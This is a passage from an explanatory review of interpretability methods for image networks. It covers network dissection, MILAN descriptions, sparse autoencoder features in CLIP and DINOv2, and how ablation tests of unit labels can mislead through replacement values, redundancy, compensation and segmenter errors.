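Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas by editing photographs. In their network, the last convolutional layer feeds the class scores directly, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes to that class's score. A unit for non-blue water is one of the main contributors to "swimming hole". When they made the water in a swimming-hole photograph blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room".

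Unlike an ablation, these edits test what in the photograph activates the unit, but they also affect every other unit that responds to the changed pixels. Making the water blue also fooled other networks, which have no unit 483. This is good evidence that networks learn from Places365 to associate swimming holes with water that isn't blue, but weak evidence that this unit is responsible. The igloo edit didn't work across networks, which is more consistent with one particular unit being responsible.

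Combining the two kinds of intervention would show whether unit 483 carries the effect of the colour. The experimenter could make the water blue while holding the unit at its original activation. If the network still classified the image as "swimming hole", the unit had carried the effect.

The evidence consists of examples, some more reliable than others. When Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo edit usually still worked, but an edit that turned a street into a "fire escape" worked less often. They warn against treating their labels as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

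### Descriptions in ordinary language

A formula can only combine concepts that someone has already annotated. One unit in Mu and Andreas's network has the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape". All three objects have vertical rails, a concept missing from the annotations.

MILAN, a system that writes free descriptions of units, avoids this restriction. To build it, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, took 20,000 units from seven networks and collected the 15 images that most activated each one. They marked the active regions and asked three people per unit to describe what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the answers. For a unit with the image set E, MILAN scores each candidate description d by

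$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

The first term increases with the probability that a person would write d for these images. The second favours descriptions that people seldom give to other units. In an invented example, "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for a set of images and 0.05 for units in general, while "dog noses" has 0.06 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "dog noses" −1.43, so MILAN selects the more specific description even though it is less likely for these images.

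MILAN came closer to human descriptions than network dissection did on classifiers left out of MILAN's training. It scored 0.31 to 0.38 on a measure of similarity in meaning, while network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. MILAN still makes odd mistakes, such as "noodle dishes" for a unit that a person had described as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

Hernandez and colleagues first used the descriptions to compare broad types of unit. They ranked the units of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet by features of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, and removed 2% of the units at a time. Removing units described with many adjectives or prepositions lowered accuracy faster than removing random units. Accuracy fell less than with random removal when the removed units had descriptions containing very dissimilar words.

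This comparison is weak evidence about whether the descriptions are right, because it mixes units from different layers, as some of the rankings by selectivity did. Units described with adjectives are most common in early layers and units described with dissimilar words in late layers, so the difference in damage may come from the layers alone. Removing random units from the same layers would have been a better control.

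The researchers repeated the editing test on a unit whose description mentions both animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian", an ImageNet class that contains amphibious vehicles. The researchers took this as a confusion with animals, but the classification was close to correct, so the example is not evidence that the unit makes the network confuse animals with vehicles.

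### Removing the units that respond to text

The best test of MILAN's descriptions uses a network that learned to rely on text written in its training images. Hernandez and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training photographs each and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of them. They trained a new ResNet18 on these photographs, so it could learn to use the name as well as the object to identify the class. They tested it on 1,000 other photographs, each with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, which was usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

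Next, they ran MILAN on 1,024 units and selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these alone and measured the loss of accuracy on validation photographs, which resembled the training set. Finally, they removed more and more of the units together, starting with those whose individual removal reduced accuracy the least.

| Units removed | Accuracy with misleading text |
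|---|---|
| none | 58.8% |
| 13 text units | 63.7% |
| 8 text units, a number chosen without the test photographs | 61.9% |
| units ranked the same way, whatever their description | below 59.8% |

Removing 13 units gave the network about 49 more correct answers on the 1,000 photographs and closed 44% of the gap between its accuracy with and without misleading text. Removing eight units gave 31 more correct answers and closed 28% of the gap. The eight-unit figure is fairer, because someone repairing a network in practice would not have the test photographs to decide when to stop removing units.

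This experiment tests labels better than most of the earlier ablations in classifiers because the label predicts an improvement. Removing units usually damages a network, and a loss of accuracy on bedrooms fits many labels besides "bed", but general damage is unlikely to make a network better at ignoring a wrong word. The label also identifies in advance which photographs the network should classify more accurately, so the researchers didn't have to decide afterwards whether the affected classes made sense.

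The control shows that removing unimportant units does not by itself produce the same gain. The match is imperfect, though, because the 13 lowest-ranked units out of 1,024 have scores at least as low as the 13 lowest-ranked out of 300. A stricter comparison would pair each text unit with an equally important unit that has a different description.

The order of removal may also have hidden part of the effect. Half of the photographs used to rank the units carried the correct class name, and units that respond to text help classify these photographs. The text units that influenced the network most would therefore tend to rank as important and stay in the network.

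The label "sharp strokes in that corner" fits the result almost as well as "text", because all the writing was in the same corner. A unit that responded to any sharp strokes there would have caused the same errors, and removing it would have brought the same improvement. Moving the text, or replacing it with a meaningless pattern in the same place, would distinguish the two labels. The large number of text units also calls for caution, because half of the training photographs had writing on them, and many units could have writing in some of their 15 strongest images without depending on it.

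### Learned features in vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches, represent each patch by a vector, and exchange information between the vectors at each layer. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information about the whole image. Researchers often study these networks through the features of a sparse autoencoder, labeling each feature from the patches or images that activate it most. Surkov and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders for image generation.

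In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on a late layer. Much as Surkov and colleagues did, they added a feature's pattern to an image patch's original vector or subtracted it. This left the rest of the vector unchanged, so the autoencoder's approximation error didn't affect the result.

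In the researchers' main example, a bird classifier built on CLIP recognises a blue jay. The feature most active on its wing also responds to blue feathers in other photographs. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers. The label "blue feathers" predicts this change, but so does "blue jay wing". Suppressing the same feature in photographs of other blue birds would distinguish the two labels.

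A second experiment is closer to the tests on generators because the model labels each part of the image. The researchers used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions, and added a layer that assigns each patch to a category such as "sand" or "water". They then suppressed a sand feature in every patch of a beach scene. The patches labeled "sand" changed to "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels of the other patches hardly changed. These other patches serve as a control within the same image. The blue jay example has no such control.

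Stevens and colleagues support their claims with examples that people find through an interactive program, rather than with success rates. They prefer this to automatic measures because users can explore how features interact. But like GANPaint, the program doesn't show how often a labelled feature fails.

Their work also illustrates how much a label can depend on which images someone inspects. One DINOv2 feature was active on pictures of Brazil, including those that activated a "Brazil" feature in CLIP. But the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated the DINOv2 feature showed lamps.

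### Steering CLIP towards a word

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many features have a focused effect. They compared CLIP's output with 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. Then they set one feature to a very high activation in all patches and recorded how the probabilities changed. Their steerability score is based on the squares of these changes. If a feature moves all the probability evenly onto n words, the score is about 1/n.

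In a late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features, or 11%, scored above 0.10. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One, labelled "dragon", made CLIP choose "dragon" whatever the image showed. A feature labelled "apache" spread the probability over related words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

The labels of the other 89% may still be correct. Joseph and colleagues give three possible reasons for a diffuse effect: the feature may not influence CLIP's output, it may need other features to be active as well, or the vocabulary may lack a word for it. They suspect the last reason for a feature that promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but none clearly more than the others.

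A high score doesn't confirm a label either. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5, well above the threshold. The score measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether it matches the images used to name the feature.

Joseph and colleagues also compared features with CLIP's own neurons in the same layer. Steering a quarter of the features (12,288) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. That is fewer than five words per hundred features, compared with about 26 per hundred neurons. The sparse autoencoder lets an experimenter reach many more words, but its typical feature is no easier to steer than the typical neuron.

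### Suppressing a misleading attribute

The same researchers ran a test similar to the removal of MILAN's text units. CLIP sometimes relies on an attribute that should not matter, such as blond hair when it classifies the gender of celebrities in CelebA photographs. Suppressing features for blondness should help most in the group for which hair colour is misleading. In a second task, Waterbirds, CLIP has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in images where both kinds of bird have been pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Suppressing background features should help there.

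To select features, the researchers compared average activations on images with and without the attribute. They set the cut-off on validation images in two ways. With the strict setting, they aimed to raise both overall accuracy and accuracy in the weakest group. With the relaxed setting, they accepted a loss of up to 4% in other groups. The table gives the accuracy in the weakest group for the best layer and the best autoencoder.

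| Task and setting | No intervention | Chosen features | Random features | Chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.78% | 81.11% | 77.78% | 78.89% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.78% | 86.67% | 78.89% | 80.56% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.43% | 24.61% | 22.43% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.43% | 36.60% | 22.59% | 22.43% |

Taking the best of many layers and autoencoders exaggerates the gains, but the random features went through the same selection and barely improved anything, so the choice of features matters. The effects are small, though. The published percentages for CelebA fit a weakest group of 180 photographs, so the strict setting gained six correct answers and the relaxed one 16. On Waterbirds, even the best result is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so CLIP must still have relied on the background.

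Suppressing text features worked better. Joseph and colleagues wrote misleading words on photographs and looked for features that were more active on these photographs than on the originals. They then added features with similar patterns, for a total of 495 out of 49,152. Suppressing these features raised accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading text from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points.

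These gains agree with the label "text", and the small loss in performance suggests that the features do little else that CLIP needs for recognising objects. However, the experiment does not include a comparison with suppressing 495 random features. It supports the label for the set as a whole but does not show that every suppressed feature responds to text, since some are in the set only because they resemble others.

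### Turning the change back into a picture

In all of these tests, the experimenter has to infer a feature's meaning from a change in the classifier's answer. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, instead use a separately trained decoder to turn the altered patch vectors back into an image. The effect of changing a classifier's feature then becomes visible, much as it is in a generator. This is particularly useful when several features are active in the same places. For example, the images that most activate one bird feature suggest that it represents pale tail feathers, but it could also represent a certain pose or a bird in flight. When the researchers raised the feature's activation, the tail in the decoded image became whiter.

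They also measured how well different kinds of evidence explain a feature. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received the evidence and two new photographs and had to predict which photograph activated the feature more. The two photographs looked similar but activated the feature to very different degrees. The study covered two vision transformers and four collections of photographs, for a total of eight settings.

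| Evidence | Bird and car photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| written description of the strongest images | 59.0% to 62.8% | 71.1% and 74.1% |
| strongest images | 61.0% to 67.4% | 71.8% and 74.7% |
| strongest and weakest images | 67.9% to 73.2% | 73.5% and 76.9% |
| the same, plus decoded interventions | 69.2% to 74.8% | 73.9% and 76.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the written descriptions of features for birds and cars contained little usable information. Many probably named something present in both photographs. Adding the interventions helped in seven of the eight settings, but by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. Seeing images that do not activate the feature helped more.

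Changing a feature also doesn't always have the intended effect on the feature itself. When Gu and colleagues fed the decoded images back into the network, the activations of single patch features had moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, where chance would give about half. Some of the failures may come from the decoder, which has to render the change before the network can detect it. For features of the class token the figure was 87.0%, but changing one of these required combining many patch features. With fewer than about 32 patch features, the intervention was less specific than one that used no learned features.

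Other recent work reports similar gaps. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used CLIP features to steer an image generator and found that features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder tended to produce noisier images than features from their modified version. They class some of their examples as partial successes or failures. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier experiments, not specific to vision, in which steering a feature had effects that one would not expect from the contexts that activate it.

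*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that such a test can go wrong when a learned feature matches a concept with its sign reversed, so that raising the feature reduces the concept. The usual matching score ignores the sign, and the first version of the paper's steering code pushed such features in the wrong direction. The paper also proposes dividing the change in the intended target by the average change in everything else. If suppressing a feature lowered its target by 0.8 and moved the others by 0.02 on average, the ratio would be 40, while a ratio near 1 would mean the target changed about as much as the rest.

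None of these figures measures how often labels fail. The 11% in CLIP is the share of features with a concentrated effect, and the 64.4% is the share of features that moved in the intended direction, whatever their names. To measure that failure rate, researchers would have to write the labels first, steer a random sample of the labelled features, and count how often the named property changed more than others. Joseph and colleagues' list of 5,000 words would be a convenient place to start, because researchers could use it to compare each label automatically with the words that the feature promotes.

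## What can make these tests mislead

A unit can fail a causal test with a correct label or pass one with a wrong label. The causes include the choice of value that replaces the unit's activation and mistakes by the network that counts the trees. Each problem can be at least partly fixed, but the main experiments used only some of the fixes.

### When zero is not neutral

Ablation should remove only the information in a unit's activation. But an ablated unit still has to take some value, and a value that later layers rarely receive can do damage of its own. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their average activation.

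These networks turn all negative activations into zero, so later layers often receive zeros. The average, however, can be a value that the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on nine images out of ten and at 10 on the tenth has an average of 1.

Zero came out worse in a language model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several replacements for parts of GPT-2 small, including these four:

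- zero
- the mean, which is the part's average output over the data
- a resampled value, which is the part's output on another input chosen at random
- an optimal constant, which gradient descent adjusts until the network's output stays as close as possible to the original

None of these values depends on the current input, so all four remove the same information. Any difference in damage must therefore come from the new value. That value can make the network treat the input as a different one, or form a combination with the other activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing, as distinct from deletion, which is the loss of the information.

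In a made-up example, a unit outputs 5 on half of the images and 7 on the other half. The rest of the network depends on the exact value, and its error is the squared difference between the correct value and the one it receives.

| Replacement | Value | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | (25 + 49) / 2 = 37 |
| resampled | 5 or 7 at random | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |
| mean | 6 | 1 |
| optimal constant | 6 | 1 |

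Losing the information adds only 1 to the error here, and the other 36 points under zero ablation come from spoofing. The mean is also the optimal constant in this example because the error is squared, but in general the two differ. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. This includes random replacements, because their expected damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants.

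Li and Janson tested the replacements on sentences about two people, which the model had to complete with the right name. For the median part of the network, the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero. Nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing that part was therefore spoofing.

Setting outputs to zero also distorted the ranking of the parts. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each part's output with the one it produced when the sentence had different names, which changes little besides the relevant information. The ranking under the optimal constant correlated with this reference at 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero.

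These figures don't show how much spoofing contributed to the results for ski resorts or church trees, where Bau and colleagues always replaced activations with zero. Zero is an ordinary value in VGG-16, which also turns negative activations into zero. It is a less obvious choice in the Progressive GANs, whose units can take small negative values. Repeating an ablation with several replacement values would show whether the conclusion depends on the value chosen.

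The optimal constant is not ideal for every test of a label, because it keeps the output close to the original. In a generator that usually produces trees, it might leave the tree units partly on. A more natural replacement would be each unit's average activation at places without trees. *GAN Dissection* used the corresponding average at doors to insert them.

### Values beyond the normal range

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If a unit's activation is a with the concept and a′ without it, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing the activation with v gives

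$$\text{dose} = \frac{v - m}{(a - a')/2}$$

Suppose a tree unit's activation is 6 where there is a tree and 2 where there is none. The midpoint is 4, and each unit of dose is a distance of 2 from it. Leaving the activation at 6 is therefore a dose of +1, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Setting it to 0 is a dose of −2, a change 50% larger than removing the tree signal requires. Forcing it to 12 is a dose of +4.

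Ahmad and colleagues tested doses from +1 down to −7 in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Between +1 and −1, the contributions of later units changed almost linearly with the dose, but below −1 they levelled off. An effect at an extreme dose therefore poorly predicts the effect at ordinary activations.

The same caution applies to the very high activations that Joseph and colleagues forced on CLIP features, and to the multiplier of −30 in SAeUron. Such values may act through connections that the network otherwise hardly uses, so a positive result doesn't show that the feature has the same influence in normal operation.

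To check whether a result depends on unusually high activations, experimenters can set the unit to several values and report those within its normal range separately. If a "door" label is correct, the generator should produce more door pixels as the activation rises towards the unit's usual value at doors. If doors appear only at several times that value, the label describes only what an experimenter can force the generator to do.

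### Units that can replace one another

Ablation can miss a unit's effect entirely when another unit does the same job. Suppose that units A and B both have the value 1 wherever a generated image shows a tree, and that the strength of the tree signal is

signal = the smaller of 1 and A + B.

| Units removed | Signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | – |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

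If units were ranked by the damage from removing each one alone, A and B would come last, alongside a unit C that does nothing. The ski resort ranking used single removals, so it could have missed such pairs. Insertion would reveal them, because forcing A to 1 in a patch without trees raises the signal from 0 to 1. If a unit passes the insertion test but fails the ablation test, redundancy is a likely reason.

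Units can also be partly redundant. If A and B are both 0.6, the signal is still 1, and removing either unit lowers it by 0.4. These two drops add up to 0.8, but removing both units lowers the signal by 1. When the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops, it is a sign that each unit partly compensates for the loss of the other.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a much larger gap in an image classifier that combines two types of block, each far bigger than a unit. Removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total damage from removing them one at a time.

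Removing all units with the same label at once is the simplest remedy, but it misses any backup unit that has a different label or no label. Testing every pair of units would catch it, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method for language models that takes less computation. It removes a chosen set first and then ranks the remaining parts by how much their effect has grown. In the example above, removing A raises the effect of B from 0 to 1, while the effect of C stays at 0. The method recovered a group of backup components that earlier researchers had documented in a language model.

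Unit 314's activity in the kitchen generator predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but many large windows appear while the unit is inactive. Bau and colleagues suggest that other units could be drawing those, which would be another form of redundancy.

Removing unit 314 could have little effect on windows in images where the unit is inactive. If all images with windows had the same window area, and removing the unit erased half of that area in the 60% of images where it was active, the average loss would be only 30%. Reporting the loss separately for images where the unit was active would show its full effect.

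### Compensation by later layers

Later layers of a network can also compensate for a removal. The best evidence comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took a model with 7 billion parameters and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

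When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that contributed 10 points would therefore lower the final score by only about 3. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer but now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because removing it has a weak effect.

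Researchers had suspected that dropout causes such backups, but this model had no dropout.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a network can compensate for a removed unit without reacting to the damage. Suppose that one unit adds 10 to a score and a later unit always subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds. The intact network's score is 10 − 7 = 3. Removing the first unit lowers the score to 0, a drop of only 3, because the later unit follows the same rule and now has nothing to subtract. Of 81 later units and similar components that they tested, 68 responded in proportion to the earlier signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

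It is unclear how far this applies to image networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added, even without an ablation. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering such models takes extreme amplification. The other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, don't show this pattern. The paper also cites work on vision transformers in which the layers reinforce one another.

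The effect of a removal also depends on the network's design. Many image classifiers have shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block, and removing one block from such a network usually does little harm. VGG-16 has no shortcuts, so its data must pass through every layer in turn. The damage can also vary a great deal with depth within an image classifier. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that removals did the most harm in two of the deeper layers, possibly because no other layer duplicated their features.

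The same study shows why it matters that Bau and colleagues did not retrain their networks. Retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of the original, even after the removal of about 80% of the filters in the two most sensitive layers. Ablation followed by retraining measures what a network can learn to do without, so it gives little evidence of what the removed units were doing.

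It is not known whether the Progressive GANs compensate for ablated units. Bau and colleagues traced the effect of inserting door units through the later layers, but did not report doing the same for ablations. Recording the table units in later layers before and after an ablation in layer4 would show whether they lose their activity and then recover it.

### Choosing units by label or by effect

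Bau and colleagues chose the tree and door units in their 2020 experiments by label, so those experiments test the labels. They chose the ski resort units by their effect on the class. Those units would have mattered to the class whatever their labels were, so their effect alone is no evidence that the labels are right.

Labels read after units have been chosen for their effect can still provide a test if the experimenter decides beforehand which labels to expect and calculates how many would occur by chance. Suppose that 50 of a layer's 512 units are labelled "tree". A random set of 20 units would contain about two of them. If a search for the 20 units with the most effect on trees found 15 labelled "tree", the label would be a good guide to the effect, provided that the search had not started from the labels.

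Choosing units by their measured effect also favours those whose effects were overestimated by chance. If no unit in a layer of 512 had any effect on a class, random variation between photographs could still give each measured effect a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The 20 units with the largest measured effects would then average about 2 points. If their effects were measured again on photographs not used to choose them, the average would be about zero.

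Testing on held-out photographs guards against choosing a unit that matched a concept only by chance, but it does not correct a wrong label. A unit that responds to leafy texture but is mistaken for a tree unit on one set of photographs will probably be mistaken for one on the next set too.

Removing the same number of random units, as in the experiment on image defects, is a fair control only if those units are about as active as the chosen ones. If the random units are less active, removing the chosen units could erase more trees simply because it changes the network's activations more.

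Kousar and Zia matched the size of the change exactly. They replaced a block's output with its mean and recorded the change at every position. They then shuffled these changes among the channels and applied them to the original output. The shuffled changes enter at the same place but have no relation to what the block computed.

When this control was run on 50,000 photographs, the effects of real and shuffled changes on the accuracy of the smallest MambaVision model differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average across its blocks. Most of the damage from removing a block therefore reflected the size and location of the change. The difference was small partly because removing any one of this model's blocks lowers accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones.

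A control for the tree units would take the changes that zeroing makes in those 20 units and apply them to 20 other units at the same positions. If the trees shrank just as much, the experiment would no longer support the label. But the control can push a unit whose activation is normally low far outside its usual range. To check for this, Kousar and Zia also reversed the sign of the change in randomly chosen channels, which keeps the size of each channel's change the same.

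The remaining control is to measure other concepts. An invented result for church scenes shows what it can add:

| Units removed | Change in trees | Change in doors | Change in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tree units | −50% | −3% | +5% |
| 20 door units | −2% | −45% | −40% |

The full table shows that the door units affect windows almost as much as doors, so "opening in a wall" would be a better label. An experimenter who counted only door pixels would miss this and accept the "door" label. Making such a table requires no new images, because the segmenter can mark all its concepts in the existing ones.

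### When the segmenter is wrong

Every pixel count in the generator experiments depends on the segmenter. In the 2020 study it could mark 335 classes of object, with a mean IoU of 23.4%. If it marked as many pixels as an object covers, that IoU would mean that only about 38% of the marked pixels were correct. The mean covers many kinds of object, so the segmenter may well do better on some, such as trees. Its IoU was slightly higher for parts of objects, at 28.8%, and much higher for materials, at 54.2%.

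Constant segmentation errors matter less than changing ones, because the experiments compare images before and after an intervention. If the segmenter always finds 60% of the tree pixels, the measured share removed is still correct. It becomes wrong when the intervention changes the error rate. For example, if an ablation shrinks the trees from 100 pixels to 60, the segmenter might find 60% of the pixels in the large trees but only 40% in the small ones. It would then count 60 pixels before and 24 after, so a true loss of 40% would look like a loss of 60%. The ablation in the church generator did leave smaller trees, so the reported 53.3% could contain this kind of error.

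Using the same segmenter to label the units and to score the effect can also hide labeling errors. If the segmenter mistakes hedges for trees, a hedge unit will get the label "tree". Removing that unit will remove hedges, the segmenter will detect fewer trees, and the wrong label will seem to pass the causal test. More images would not help, since the segmenter makes the same mistake in both steps. Instead, a second segmenter trained on different data could score the effect, or people could mark the trees in a few hundred pairs of images.

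The segmenter also mislabels images that don't look like real photographs. Bau and colleagues noticed this in an older bedroom generator, WGAN-GP, which often produced distorted pictures. Some of its units got labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building", which make little sense for a bedroom.

To fix this, they scored each unit by FID, as in the search for units that cause defects, and ignored the labels of units that scored 55 or more. This removed the implausible labels. However, the right cut-off depends on the generator, and a bad FID does not always mean bad images, as Tousi and colleagues later found. The filter also applies only to labelling, so it does not catch strange images that the intervention itself produces, such as a door in the sky.

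### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues compared the segmenter's labels with human descriptions for all 512 units in layer4 of the living room generator. For each unit, five to nine people saw the image patches that activated it most and described them in one or two words, which produced 3,728 descriptions in total.

| Step | Units |
|---|---|
| in the layer | 512 |
| at least half of the people used the same word | 201 |
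| the segmenter also gave a confident label | 154 |
| most raters judged the segmenter's label accurate | 149 |

The segmenter's label matched the people's word exactly for 104 of the 154 units. Most of the other labels were close, such as "painting" where people wrote "picture". So when a unit in this layer has a label from both people and the segmenter, the segmenter's label is nearly always acceptable.

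The 149 successful labels are 97% of those that people rated, but they cover only 29% of the layer's units. People did not agree on a word for 311 units, so the check does not show how accurate the segmenter's labels are for those. People named another 47 units consistently, but the segmenter gave them no confident label. One of these was active on the white bars along the top and bottom of some images, and the segmenter has no category for them. An experiment that selects units by their labels leaves such units out, even if they have a clear effect.

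### Labels that are true but incomplete

A unit may respond to more than its best-matching concept. The living room unit that people labeled "sofa" and dissection labeled "ceiling" was active on both. Freiesleben discusses a unit in another network that responds most strongly to artificial images containing cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. He doubts that such images show that the unit has any meaning. But Mu and Andreas also found mixed units using ordinary photographs, and judged that 31% of the units they inspected responded to at least some unrelated things.

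A unit with more than one concept can pass a causal test for just one of them. Suppose a unit in the church generator helps to draw both trees and clock faces, and removing it erases half of each. The tree count falls by 50%, as the label "tree" predicts. If clocks cover 0.2% of the pixels, losing half of them changes only a thousandth of the picture, so the rest of the scene looks intact. The label is true, but removing the unit to erase trees would also damage the clocks.

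Measuring the relative change in every concept would reveal this, since the amounts of tree and clock would both fall by half. With 335 kinds of object, a few rare ones will change noticeably by chance, so the experimenter should use new images to confirm any unexpected effect.

Removing units in sets makes incomplete labels harder to detect. For example, 20 units might each help to draw trees and a second object that is different for each unit. Removing all 20 takes away all of their contributions to trees, but each of the other objects loses only one unit's contribution, and the remaining units may make up for it. The set would then look highly specific to trees, although "tree" is an incomplete label for every unit in it. To find each unit's second object, the experimenter also has to test the units one at a time, preferably by insertion, because redundancy can hide the effect of a single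 removal.
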